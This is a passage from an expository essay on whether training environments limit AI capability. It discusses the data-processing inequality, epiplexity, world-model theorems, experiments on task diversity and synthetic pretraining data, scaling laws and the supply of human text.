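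The theorem does describe a binding limit, since no improvement to the learner helps in an environment made up only of fair coin flips. But such an environment has no richness at all, unlike any real one.

### What processing cannot add

The data-processing inequality is a more serious candidate for a limit. Let *X* be some source in the world, *Y* the data a learner has about it, and *Z* anything computed from *Y* alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Then

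$$I(Z;X) \le I(Y;X)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose one of eight equally likely suspects committed a burglary, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty about who did it. A witness reports that the burglar was left-handed, which provides one bit by narrowing the list to the four left-handed suspects. A detective can summarize or translate the report, but can't narrow the list further without other evidence. A fingerprint from the scene would help because it is new evidence, and the inequality applies only to what someone computes from the evidence they already have.

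The same applies to a model that writes its own training text. The training environment sets a hard limit on the facts about the world that this text can add. Any fact missing from everything the model learned from has to come from outside the model, for example from a laboratory experiment.

Skill is different, because a learner can often compute it from information it already has. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by minimax, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and then works backward, assuming that each player picks the best option. Perfect play therefore contains no information beyond the rules. But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the program would never finish. A player who has only read the rules is a beginner. AlphaGo Zero started at that level and reached superhuman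 play by computation.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chess. The rules take up a few hundred bytes, but the networks of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, have tens of millions of parameters. Neither program violates the inequality, which doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. Classical information theory treats a pair of large primes and their product as equivalent, but they aren't equivalent for a real learner, because multiplying the primes is easy and recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. The inequality therefore limits which facts about an outside source a learner can acquire, but not how skilled it can become at something it can work out.

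### Structure for a learner with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They call it epiplexity. Take some data *X* and a time limit *T*. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, let *P\** be the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

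The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the surprisal that remains when the program predicts the data. The data's epiplexity, *S_T(X)*, is the length of *P\**. The surprisal under *P\** is the time-bounded entropy, *H_T(X)*, which is the part of the data that looks random to this learner.

An invented example with 10,000 bits of data shows how the definition works.

| Program | Length | Remaining surprisal | Total | Running time |
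|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin flip | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | Seconds |
| Use the main patterns | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | Seconds |
| Use many minor patterns too | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,500 | Seconds |
| Run the exact rule behind the data | 200 | 0 | 200 | A million years |

With a time limit of a day, the second program has the lowest total, so the data contains 1,000 bits of structure and 6,000 bits of randomness. With no time limit, the last program has the lowest total, and the same data contains 200 bits of structure and no randomness. The faster program is longer because it has to use knowledge of patterns in place of a calculation that would take too long. A strong Go player uses a feel for good shapes on the board in the same way.

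Epiplexity excludes repetition and noise, so it is close to a formal definition of richness. A harder case is the pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell apart from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to a learner limited to fast algorithms, such a string is almost entirely random and has almost no structure, even though a short program produced it.

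Richness therefore depends partly on the learner. With more computation, a learner can find more structure in an environment that seemed to have nothing left to teach. Holding the environment fixed and improving the learner is still the right way to test whether the environment caps capability, but one improvement that fails to raise capability doesn't prove that the environment is exhausted.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method plots a network's prediction error during training and measures the area between that curve and its final level. The curve stays flat on noise and drops at once on trivial data, so the area is small in both cases. The error keeps falling for a long time on rich data, so the area is larger. This method isn't rigorous. A stricter one, in which one network learns from another's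 output, usually gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used three simple rules that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells. One rule produced hardly any structure or randomness, another produced only randomness, and the third produced a good deal of both. The rules were equally short, so the length of the process that generates an environment does not reliably indicate how rich the environment is.

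They also made the training environment richer just by reordering its text. They trained networks on the same chess games in two orders. In the first, the moves came before the final board, so a network could find the board by following the moves. In the second, the board came first, and the network had to predict the moves that had led to it. This task is harder, and with enough computation it left more randomness but also put more structure into the network. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Both kinds did equally well at chess puzzles, but the networks trained on the harder order were better at judging which side was ahead.

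Another experiment bears on whether a system trained on human text can exceed the people who wrote it. A detective novelist can pick the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader trying to predict the murderer has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this with sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of how likely each symbol is to follow another. They showed a network part of the table and then the sequence. The network could look up the visible probabilities but had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, which the program that generated the sequence never did. The network learned to do both, and it learned more structure than when it was shown the whole table or none of it.

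This is good evidence that a learner can acquire abilities that the source of its data never used, but weaker evidence that it can acquire every ability it needs. When the researchers made the hidden part hard to infer, the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

For a fixed dataset, they do find a limit. Given unlimited computation, and assuming that errors keep falling along the curves researchers have observed, the structure that a network can extract from *D* tokens approaches

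$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\,\beta}\,D^{\,1-\beta}$$

The constants *β* and *D₀* describe how fast a network's error falls as it gets more data. For language, Finzi and colleagues use *β* = 0.285 and *D₀* = 1.49 billion tokens. With these values, a trillion tokens would hold about 11 gigabytes of structure, roughly 3 percent of the total information, and ten times as much text would hold about five times as much structure. In a smaller direct comparison, they found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random.

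This is the closest the theory comes to a binding cap on language models, but it caps only what more computation can achieve. The constants come from networks trained in the usual way, and a learner with a better method might have different ones. Finzi and colleagues also say that, with vastly more computation, a much simpler program might explain the data, for instance by simulating the physics behind it.

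Epiplexity has other limits as a guide to what an environment can teach. It measures how much structure a learner takes in, not whether that structure is useful, so a model could learn a great deal that doesn't help with a given task. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that it covers the structure available in principle but leaves out what it takes to learn it in a finite time. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither way of estimating epiplexity gives a signal that takes little compute to produce for each batch of data, so developers can't easily train a network to seek out structure directly.

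### A game with nothing left to teach

In some environments, a learner can reach a point where there is nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first with three in a row wins. There are at most 362,880 orders in which they can fill the nine squares, so a computer can use minimax to find the best move in every position almost instantly. With best play, either player can force at least a draw.

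Suppose a program trains by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, earning 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Once it plays perfectly, every game is a draw, so none of its choices earns more than any other and training has nothing to reinforce. The training signal weakens even before then, because a program that makes a mistake in one game out of 1,000 learns very little from the other 999.

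A learner ten times better would also draw every game, as the minimum rule predicts. The rats' maze may have been too easy to reveal differences that existed, but this task leaves no room for a difference. A weaker opponent would leave some room, because a program could learn which safe moves are most likely to trap that opponent and so win more often. Once it had learned all the opponent's mistakes, it could not improve any further against that opponent.

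Chess and Go, like noughts and crosses, have a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists and sets a ceiling on skill. In noughts and crosses the ceiling is low enough to reach, and a player who reaches it has nothing more to learn from the game. Nobody has computed perfect play for chess or Go, and no player has reached it, so the ceiling does not yet limit what players can learn from either game. A designer can also raise the ceiling by enlarging the board or changing the rules.

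### What long-term goals require an agent to know

Outside games, an agent may have to pursue goals that nobody listed in advance. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves what such an agent must have learned about its environment.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fully visible to the agent, and at least two possible actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a probability *P* that never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it doesn't choose its actions at random. Each goal is either a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as eventually reaching one state and then another immediately afterward, or a choice between several such sequences.

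The main assumption is a regret bound. For every goal in this class, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out every transition probability, with an error of at most

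$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with even odds and a *δ* of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.011 if it can handle 5,001. An agent that is good at long sequences must therefore have learned an accurate model of its world, whether or not its designers gave it one.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70 percent of the time. Its first action commits it to a bet that the door will open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times in ten tries, and its goal is to win the bet. If *r* is 6, "more than six" has a 65 percent chance, so a good agent picks that. If *r* is 7, "at most seven" has a 62 percent chance, so the agent switches. We can infer from the switch that the door opens about 70 percent of the time, and more tries make the estimate more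 precise. An agent with a higher failure rate may choose wrongly when the two bets are nearly equal, which makes the estimate less precise.

An agent with short-sighted goals doesn't need to know its environment's transition probabilities. If success depends only on what happens next, the agent just has to know which action is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether two actions have a 90 and 10 percent chance of success or 51 and 50. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices put no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. A very rich training environment could therefore teach an agent little about how the environment works if the tasks reward only immediate results.

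No real agent is this reliable on every goal, so the researchers also tested a weaker condition. They trained agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities, though the researchers tested only one kind of small environment.

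Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to generalize can't exceed its ability to learn how the world works. The environment has to provide the experience needed for that learning. Estimating a probability near one-half to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,500 tries, so doing this for all 100 combinations of state and action in their small environment takes roughly 250,000. The real world has far more combinations, but a learner can avoid most of the tries by noticing that many combinations follow the same laws. Their theorem supports the claim that experience is necessary and gives some idea of how much, but it doesn't show that current learners have already learned all they can from the experience they have.

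*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided *δ* is below one-half. But the goals still have to refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying state. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

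Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the regret bound itself. They prove that a suboptimal agent that looks only at the current state can't keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get longer without limit. Intuitively, small errors compound. If an agent is 99 percent as likely as the best one to succeed at each independent step, it is 37 percent as likely to succeed at all of 100 steps, and about 0.004 percent as likely at all of 1,000. They instead guarantee accuracy for one transition at a time. This fits real tasks, since an agent booking a flight has to know how to log in but can be completely wrong about pages it never visits. It also demands less of the training environment, which has to be rich only in the parts that the tasks depend on.

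### Worlds bigger than the agent

The big world hypothesis is that the world is always larger and more complex than any agent in it. An agent therefore never has room for a complete solution and does best by continually adapting to whatever it currently faces. Since a larger agent could always do better, the limit on capability is in the agent on this view, whereas Chollet places it in the environment.

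Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a finite part of a world that can carry out any computation. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off depending on their neighbors. An agent there would be a pattern covering a patch of the grid. However large the patch is, the world contains it and everything around it, so the agent can't hold a full copy of its world.

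They propose that such an agent should maximize "interactivity", which is high when its future behavior is complex but still predictable from its past experience. They prove that the agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal. In their experiments, networks without the usual nonlinear steps sustained more interactivity as they got larger, but standard deep networks had trouble sustaining it at all. So an environment with more to learn doesn't guarantee that a given agent will keep learning.

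It is hard to dispute that an agent is smaller than its world. The conclusion that it should never stop learning is less certain, because it relies on interactivity, which rewards an agent for continually producing new behavior. An agent whose goal was never to lose at noughts and crosses could stop learning once it played perfectly, however big the world outside the game was. The size of a world is also a poor measure of its richness, since an endless record of coin flips would be bigger than any agent too.

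For machines, the main difficulty is that a training environment is only a small part of the world. By Finzi and colleagues' formula, a trillion tokens of text hold about 11 gigabytes of structure, while a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. The comparison is rough, because networks don't use all of that space efficiently to store information. But it shows that a model could be tiny compared with the world and still have plenty of room for everything it can learn from its text.

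## Experiments that vary the richness of training

A model with enough capacity to store everything in its training data may still learn little that helps it with other tasks. Developers can test for this by training two copies of the model, one in a poorer environment and one in a richer one, and then testing both on tasks that neither environment contained.

A training environment can be "richer" in several ways, as arithmetic problems for schoolchildren show. Adding more addition problems increases the *number* of tasks, including subtraction and division increases their *diversity*, and using longer sums increases their *complexity*. *Learnability* also depends on the child, because a problem teaches nothing to a child who always solves it or has no chance of solving it. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in research on AI agents, where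 "environment scaling" can mean collecting more attempts in one fixed environment, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with different rules.

### When a model stops relying on the tasks it has seen

The clearest experiment on the number of tasks comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on a simple prediction problem. Each task has eight hidden numbers. Each input is also eight numbers, and the answer is the sum of each input number times its hidden counterpart, plus noise. The model sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each answer from the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to use those examples to adapt to the task.

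A model can do this in two ways. It can *match*, which means comparing the examples with every task from training and using whichever fits best. Or it can *fit*, which means working out the hidden numbers from the examples alone. The best way to fit here is ridge regression. With a single hidden number *w* and noise of variance *σ*², its estimate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \sigma^2}$$

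Suppose training included only the tasks *w* = 1 and *w* = 4, and the model is then given a new task with *w* = 2. Its examples are an input of 1, which gives 2, and an input of 2, which gives 4. For an input of 3, the right answer is 6. A model that matches the examples to a training task predicts 3, because *w* = 1 fits them much better than *w* = 4. Ridge regression with a noise variance of 0.25 estimates *w* as 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

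Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different tasks in training while keeping the total amount of data the same. With up to about 64 tasks, the model did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression.

They then gave the model more examples of each task without adding tasks, and found that the effect changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, the extra data made the model rely more on the tasks it had seen, so it got worse at new ones. Above it, the extra data brought the model closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as possible.

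Even above the threshold, matching would have given slightly lower error on the training tasks, so the model's success on new tasks depended on not fully exploiting its training set.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the problem got harder, from 8 hidden numbers to 16 and then 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. A training environment can apparently contain a tiny sample of the possible tasks and still teach a method that works for the rest.

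Below the threshold, the environment seems to limit the learner, since more practice on the same tasks doesn't help with new ones. But the threshold depends on the learner. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so an environment of 8,000 tasks would be above the threshold for the smaller model and below it for the larger one. This is perhaps because the larger model can store more tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold, although it made the model's predictions worse overall. A developer could therefore get past the limit by changing either the learner or the environment.

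It is hard to say whether language models are above or below such a threshold. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks exactly, but they note that nobody has a clear way to divide a large body of text into tasks.

### Simple rules and complicated patterns

Cellular automata make it easier to study complexity on its own. They are simple rules for updating rows of cells, and Finzi and colleagues used them in their work on epiplexity. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbors. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules soon make every cell the same, some produce repeating patterns, some produce chaos, and a few produce complex patterns with structure at many scales.

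Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on data from one automaton rule. They then trained only the input and output layers of each copy on three new tasks, freezing the rest so that the model had to reuse what it had learned from the automaton. Two of the tasks were puzzles in which colored shapes change according to a pattern, and the third was predicting strong players' chess moves.

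Models trained on uniform or repeating patterns did worst on average. Nearly every model eventually solved the puzzles, so the researchers compared how quickly they learned, and models trained on more complex rules learned faster. Models trained on complex rules also did best at chess. But models trained on some chaotic rules, including rules 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on chess and the harder puzzle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" where patterns are hard to predict but still predictable.

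The evidence that complexity helps is stronger than the evidence that intermediate complexity helps most. Performance rose with complexity on all three tasks, and chaotic rules still beat simple ones on average. The researchers describe the peak at intermediate complexity as a qualitative observation. Models trained on rules 105 and 150 may also have transferred badly because they learned those rules badly, not because the rules were too complex. Both rules set each cell according to whether an odd or even number of the three cells is on, and neural networks often find this kind of problem hard to learn.

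Every model could have solved its training task by learning the eight-part rule and looking only at the current row. But models trained on complex patterns also used earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues suspect that using earlier rows helped these models on the new tasks, but they didn't test this by preventing the models from using them.

### Whether automata can help a model learn language

If text is useful for its structure rather than its meaning, developers could replace some of it with patterns generated by a program. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried this by adding a short stage of training on sequences from cellular automata before ordinary pretraining. The automata ran on a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states, and the rule for updating the cells was a small neural network with random weights. Every sequence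 had a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence rather than memorize it.

The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, starting with 164 million tokens of automaton data lowered perplexity on web text, mathematics and code by roughly 4 to 6 percent. This worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

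The best level of complexity depended on what the model learned next. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the data. Models later trained on web text did best after automaton data that compressed to 50 percent or more of its original size. For models later trained on code, the best automaton data compressed to between 30 and 40 percent, close to the 32 percent for the code itself. If this holds generally, no single level of complexity is best for every learner and purpose.

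A later paper, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), undermines much of the main result. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar benefit, with automaton data lowering perplexity by 5.4 percent. They then changed the size of the random numbers that the model starts with to represent tokens. This change alone lowered perplexity by 9 percent, and adding automaton data then left it about the same.

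Lee and colleagues had considered a similar explanation. They compared their automata method with starting weights that imitate some statistics of a trained network, and the automata method did better. But they did not test the simple change that removed the benefit in the later study.

Stern and colleagues also tested whether training on such data is a better use of computation than training on more ordinary text. They tried automata, sequences of nested brackets, a language of names and values to look up, and computer code. With total computation held fixed, models trained partly on any of these did not predict ordinary text significantly better than models trained only on ordinary text. This was true even when the models had only 100 million tokens of text and trained on them repeatedly. Results on other language and reasoning tests were mostly no better, apart from a few small gains at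 the lowest budgets.

Comparing training data at a fixed computing budget is the right test for a developer deciding what to buy, but it is stricter than the question of richness requires, because a richer environment could help a learner without being the most efficient way to improve it. When the researchers gave a 336-million-parameter model the automaton or bracket data in addition to its full amount of text, the extra data helped if there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from. With a billion tokens, the benefit disappeared for models with the best starting weights.

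Forgetting may be part of the reason. Models got worse at predicting the artificial data as soon as they moved on to text. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented this, but the improvement on text was not consistently significant. The largest model had 881 million parameters, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit for much larger ones, though the researchers saw no sign that the benefit grows with scale.

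In the reproduced experiment, a small change to the learner helped more than the added data did, so the data's benefit didn't show that the environment was the limit.

### More levels and more environments

Research in reinforcement learning had shown some years earlier that the number of tasks matters. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents that trained on few levels mostly learned those levels and played new ones badly. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to play new levels about as well as familiar ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels, even though a larger set is harder to memorize. But the new levels came from the same game, so the results are better evidence about the number of tasks than about their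 diversity.

In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds with varied layouts, goals and rules. AdA learned to handle unfamiliar tasks in that simulation within minutes, about as quickly as people do, and it did better when it trained on a larger pool of tasks. DeepMind also chose training tasks near the limit of what the agent could already do, so the result depended on how learnable the tasks were as well as how varied they were.

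The same two ingredients appear in training for language models. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand, covering problems such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and finding an integral. Each environment is a program that generates problems at any level of difficulty and checks the answers. The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on different numbers of the others. Models trained on more environments did better on the 50 they had never seen.

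They also used all 400 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This model had already received more than 20,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning on another large collection of problems and had largely stopped improving. The new training raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computation.

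More practice on the old problems did very little, while new problems helped. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a learner that had learned all it could from its environment. But it isn't evidence that the environment set a hard limit on capability, because the researchers didn't try a better learner on the old problems.

The new training also adjusted the difficulty of its problems to the model, so it differed in more than variety. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and training rewards each attempt according to how far it beats the average of the eight. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. To avoid this, Zeng and colleagues raised an environment's highest difficulty level by one whenever the model solved at least 90 percent of the problems at the current highest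 level.

A separate experiment tested this by training models on a single environment with either fixed or adjustable difficulty. With a fixed range, models either ran out of useful problems or wasted many attempts on problems at the wrong level, since the right level can depend on how strong the model is. Adjusting the difficulty gave better results both in that environment and on the 50 unfamiliar environments.

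*Agent-World* (2026) varied the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 for agents that use tools such as databases and web search. The average score across four test domains rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent as environments were added. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 environments, after which scores rose more slowly.

Slower progress per environment is normal and doesn't necessarily mean that a limit is near. Going from 10 environments to 500 multiplies the number by 50, while going from 500 to 1,978 multiplies it by only about four, so the later gain would be much smaller even if every doubling added the same number of points. The environments also became more diverse as their number grew, so we can't tell from this result whether number or diversity mattered more.

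Greater diversity can also expose the limits of a learning method. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) generated 36 small worlds with very different rules, including some where poison restores health and water reduces it. They tested eight methods for improving an agent from its own experience, such as rewriting its instructions or program code. A single method could raise scores by about 8 points on six of the worlds, but by only about 3 across all 36.

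Choosing a suitable method for each world did better than using any single method in all of them, so no single method captured everything the agents could have learned. In these cases, the learning method was at least part of the limit. The agents improved separately in each world, and the methods did not change the weights of the underlying language model, so the experiment doesn't show that training on diverse environments is harmful.

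### Which environments help elsewhere

Few studies have examined which kind of environment best prepares an agent for completely different work. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in three others. The four environments were WebShop (a simulated online store), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory).

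All the training runs in the main comparison started from the same model. The researchers ranked the resulting models in each unfamiliar environment and added up each model's ranks, so a lower total means the model did better across those environments. They used the length of the text describing each situation to estimate how much information an agent had to process. They estimated how much planning it had to do by counting the steps it took, with a failed attempt counted as 50 steps.

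| Training environment | Characters per situation | Steps per attempt | Total of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models best keep their abilities outside the training environment when training requires them to process a lot of information and do a lot of planning. Realism seems to matter less, since training on box-pushing puzzles worked better than training on realistic chores. But four environments are very few for identifying two causes, and neither the measure of information processing nor the measure of planning puts the environments in the same order as the final ranking. The researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

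The ranking also doesn't show that training made the model worse in other environments in all 12 comparisons. For example, the model succeeded at 38.3 percent of WebShop tasks before reinforcement learning, 35.8 percent after training in SciWorld, and 30.5 percent after training in ALFWorld. The best environments were the ones that lowered performance elsewhere the least, so this study is more about keeping old abilities than gaining new ones.

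To test whether information was a cause, the researchers added irrelevant details to the situations during training, such as a blue wall or a monitor showing a shopping page in a household task. With the same starting model, this raised total success in the other environments by 7 percent after training in ALFWorld, 33 percent after WebShop and 6 percent after Sokoban.

This is better evidence than the ranking, but it isn't evidence that a richer environment helps. A random detail about a wall adds text without adding anything to learn about the task. Such details probably help because the agent has to find the relevant information and can't rely on every situation looking the same. Characters per situation measure the amount of text, and more text can help even when the additions are only distractions.

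Having the model reason step by step before acting sometimes made a much larger difference. When it trained in ALFWorld with this reasoning, it later succeeded at 30.5 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with only 1 percent when it trained and acted without it. Both versions learned ALFWorld well, with success rates of about 83 and 73 percent. They trained in the same environment, so the environment can't have been what limited the weaker version in WebShop.

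### The search for scaling laws

Researchers have fitted curves that predict how a model's error falls as its text data grows, but they have no comparable law for environments. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) call for future research on how ability depends on the number, diversity and complexity of environments and on the length of the interactions. They say that environments are currently built in a largely empirical way and that methods for measuring diversity and complexity need much more study.

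Li and colleagues treat learnability as a separate open question. An environment may have a lot of structure but give rewards so rarely that an agent never finds it. They add that different environments probably develop different abilities, such as long-term memory or planning, and that nobody has yet systematically described which environments develop which abilities.

Finding a useful law would require experiments that change these variables one at a time. For example, researchers could build two sets of 1,000 environments, one with 100 variants of each of ten games and the other with ten variants of each of 100 games. If the two sets were matched for difficulty and length, any difference in results on new games would be due to the diversity of the games rather than the number of environments. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with a stronger model to see whether both models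 leveled off at the same point, as they should if the environment imposed a cap.

### Games that are new to the model

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in Chollet's series, consists of unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

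The same model was used in both setups, so the training environment can't explain the gap of almost 30 points between them. At least that much of the apparent lack of ability depended on the test conditions. The adapted setup is also the clearest known form of preparation. The scores don't show how much the model had practiced on similar games during reinforcement learning.

Such practice would change the explanation for the result, but the result would still be meaningful. People who take the test have usually played other games too, and the regression experiments show that practice on enough tasks can teach a method that works on new ones. If the model had trained on thousands of small games with hidden rules, a richer environment could account for much of the rise since March. Otherwise, the model must have become better at using what it learned from other kinds of training. Developers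 could find out by training two copies of the same model, one with such games and one without, and giving both the test.

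## The limited supply of human text

Developers cannot produce human writing on demand, as they can produce new games with hidden rules by running a program. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that each year web text grows by about 3 percent while pretraining compute quadruples. For years, developers could keep up by using more of the existing text. Once they have used most of it, they reach the data wall, the point at which useful new human data no longer grows as fast as training requires.

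### The error that only more data can remove

Researchers describe pretraining with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the average surprisal per token on text the model hasn't seen, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Surprisal here uses natural logarithms, so a token the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, or 1 in bits. Researchers fit the other letters to the results of many training runs. *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can predict with certainty what name a novelist will pick for a character.

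Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. As the model grows, the formula's *A*/*N*ᵃ term shrinks toward zero, and the predicted error falls toward *E* + *B*/*D*ᵇ but never below it, so the data caps the model's performance.

The best-known constants come from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models and used the results to design one called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered 240 of the results from a published graph by reading off the position and color of each point, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their constants are *E* = 1.817, *B* = 2,085 and *b* = 0.3658, compared with 1.693, 410.7 and 0.2849 in the original. With their constants, the data term for 15 trillion tokens, the size of the dataset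 for Meta's Llama 3, is

$$\frac{2085}{(15\times 10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 0.032$$

The table gives the data term for that dataset, for Chinchilla's, and for 300 trillion tokens, an estimate of all the usable public text people have written.

| Training tokens | Data term, refitted constants | Data term, original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 0.072 |
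| 300 trillion | 0.011 | 0.031 |

Going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would therefore lower the cap by only 0.02 to 0.04, or about 1 to 2 percent of the total error. These figures are rough because the largest training run behind the constants used 500 billion tokens, and 300 trillion is 600 times that. The standard error on the refitted *E* is also large. At 0.03, it is about the size of the entire data term for 15 trillion tokens.

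### Why a small error can matter a lot

More text could still improve a model's understanding while barely lowering *L*, because *L* is an average over all tokens and few of them require real understanding to predict. Most are either easy or impossible to predict.

Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on a clever step, and a single token reveals whether the model has found it. A weak model gives that token a probability of 1/50 and a strong model gives it 9/10. The difference in surprisal is ln 45, or about 3.8, which is about 0.004 per token averaged over the proof. If such proofs make up one percent of the test text, they account for a difference of only 0.00004 in the models' average surprisal per token, although only the strong model can do them.

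OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the errors of its base models on a fixed set of computer code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had an error of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with an error of about 0.76, only 0.23 lower than GPT-3.5's, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning contributed too, so the fall in error doesn't explain the whole improvement. These errors can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the test text is different.

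### How much text there is

The most widely cited estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. Pages average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

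According to one published analysis, developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of this text without making their models much worse. A model can also read the good text several times. If a fifth of the text is usable and rereading triples its value, the effective supply is about 300 trillion tokens, which matches the estimate in that analysis. About 100 trillion of those tokens are different text, and the rest come from rereading.

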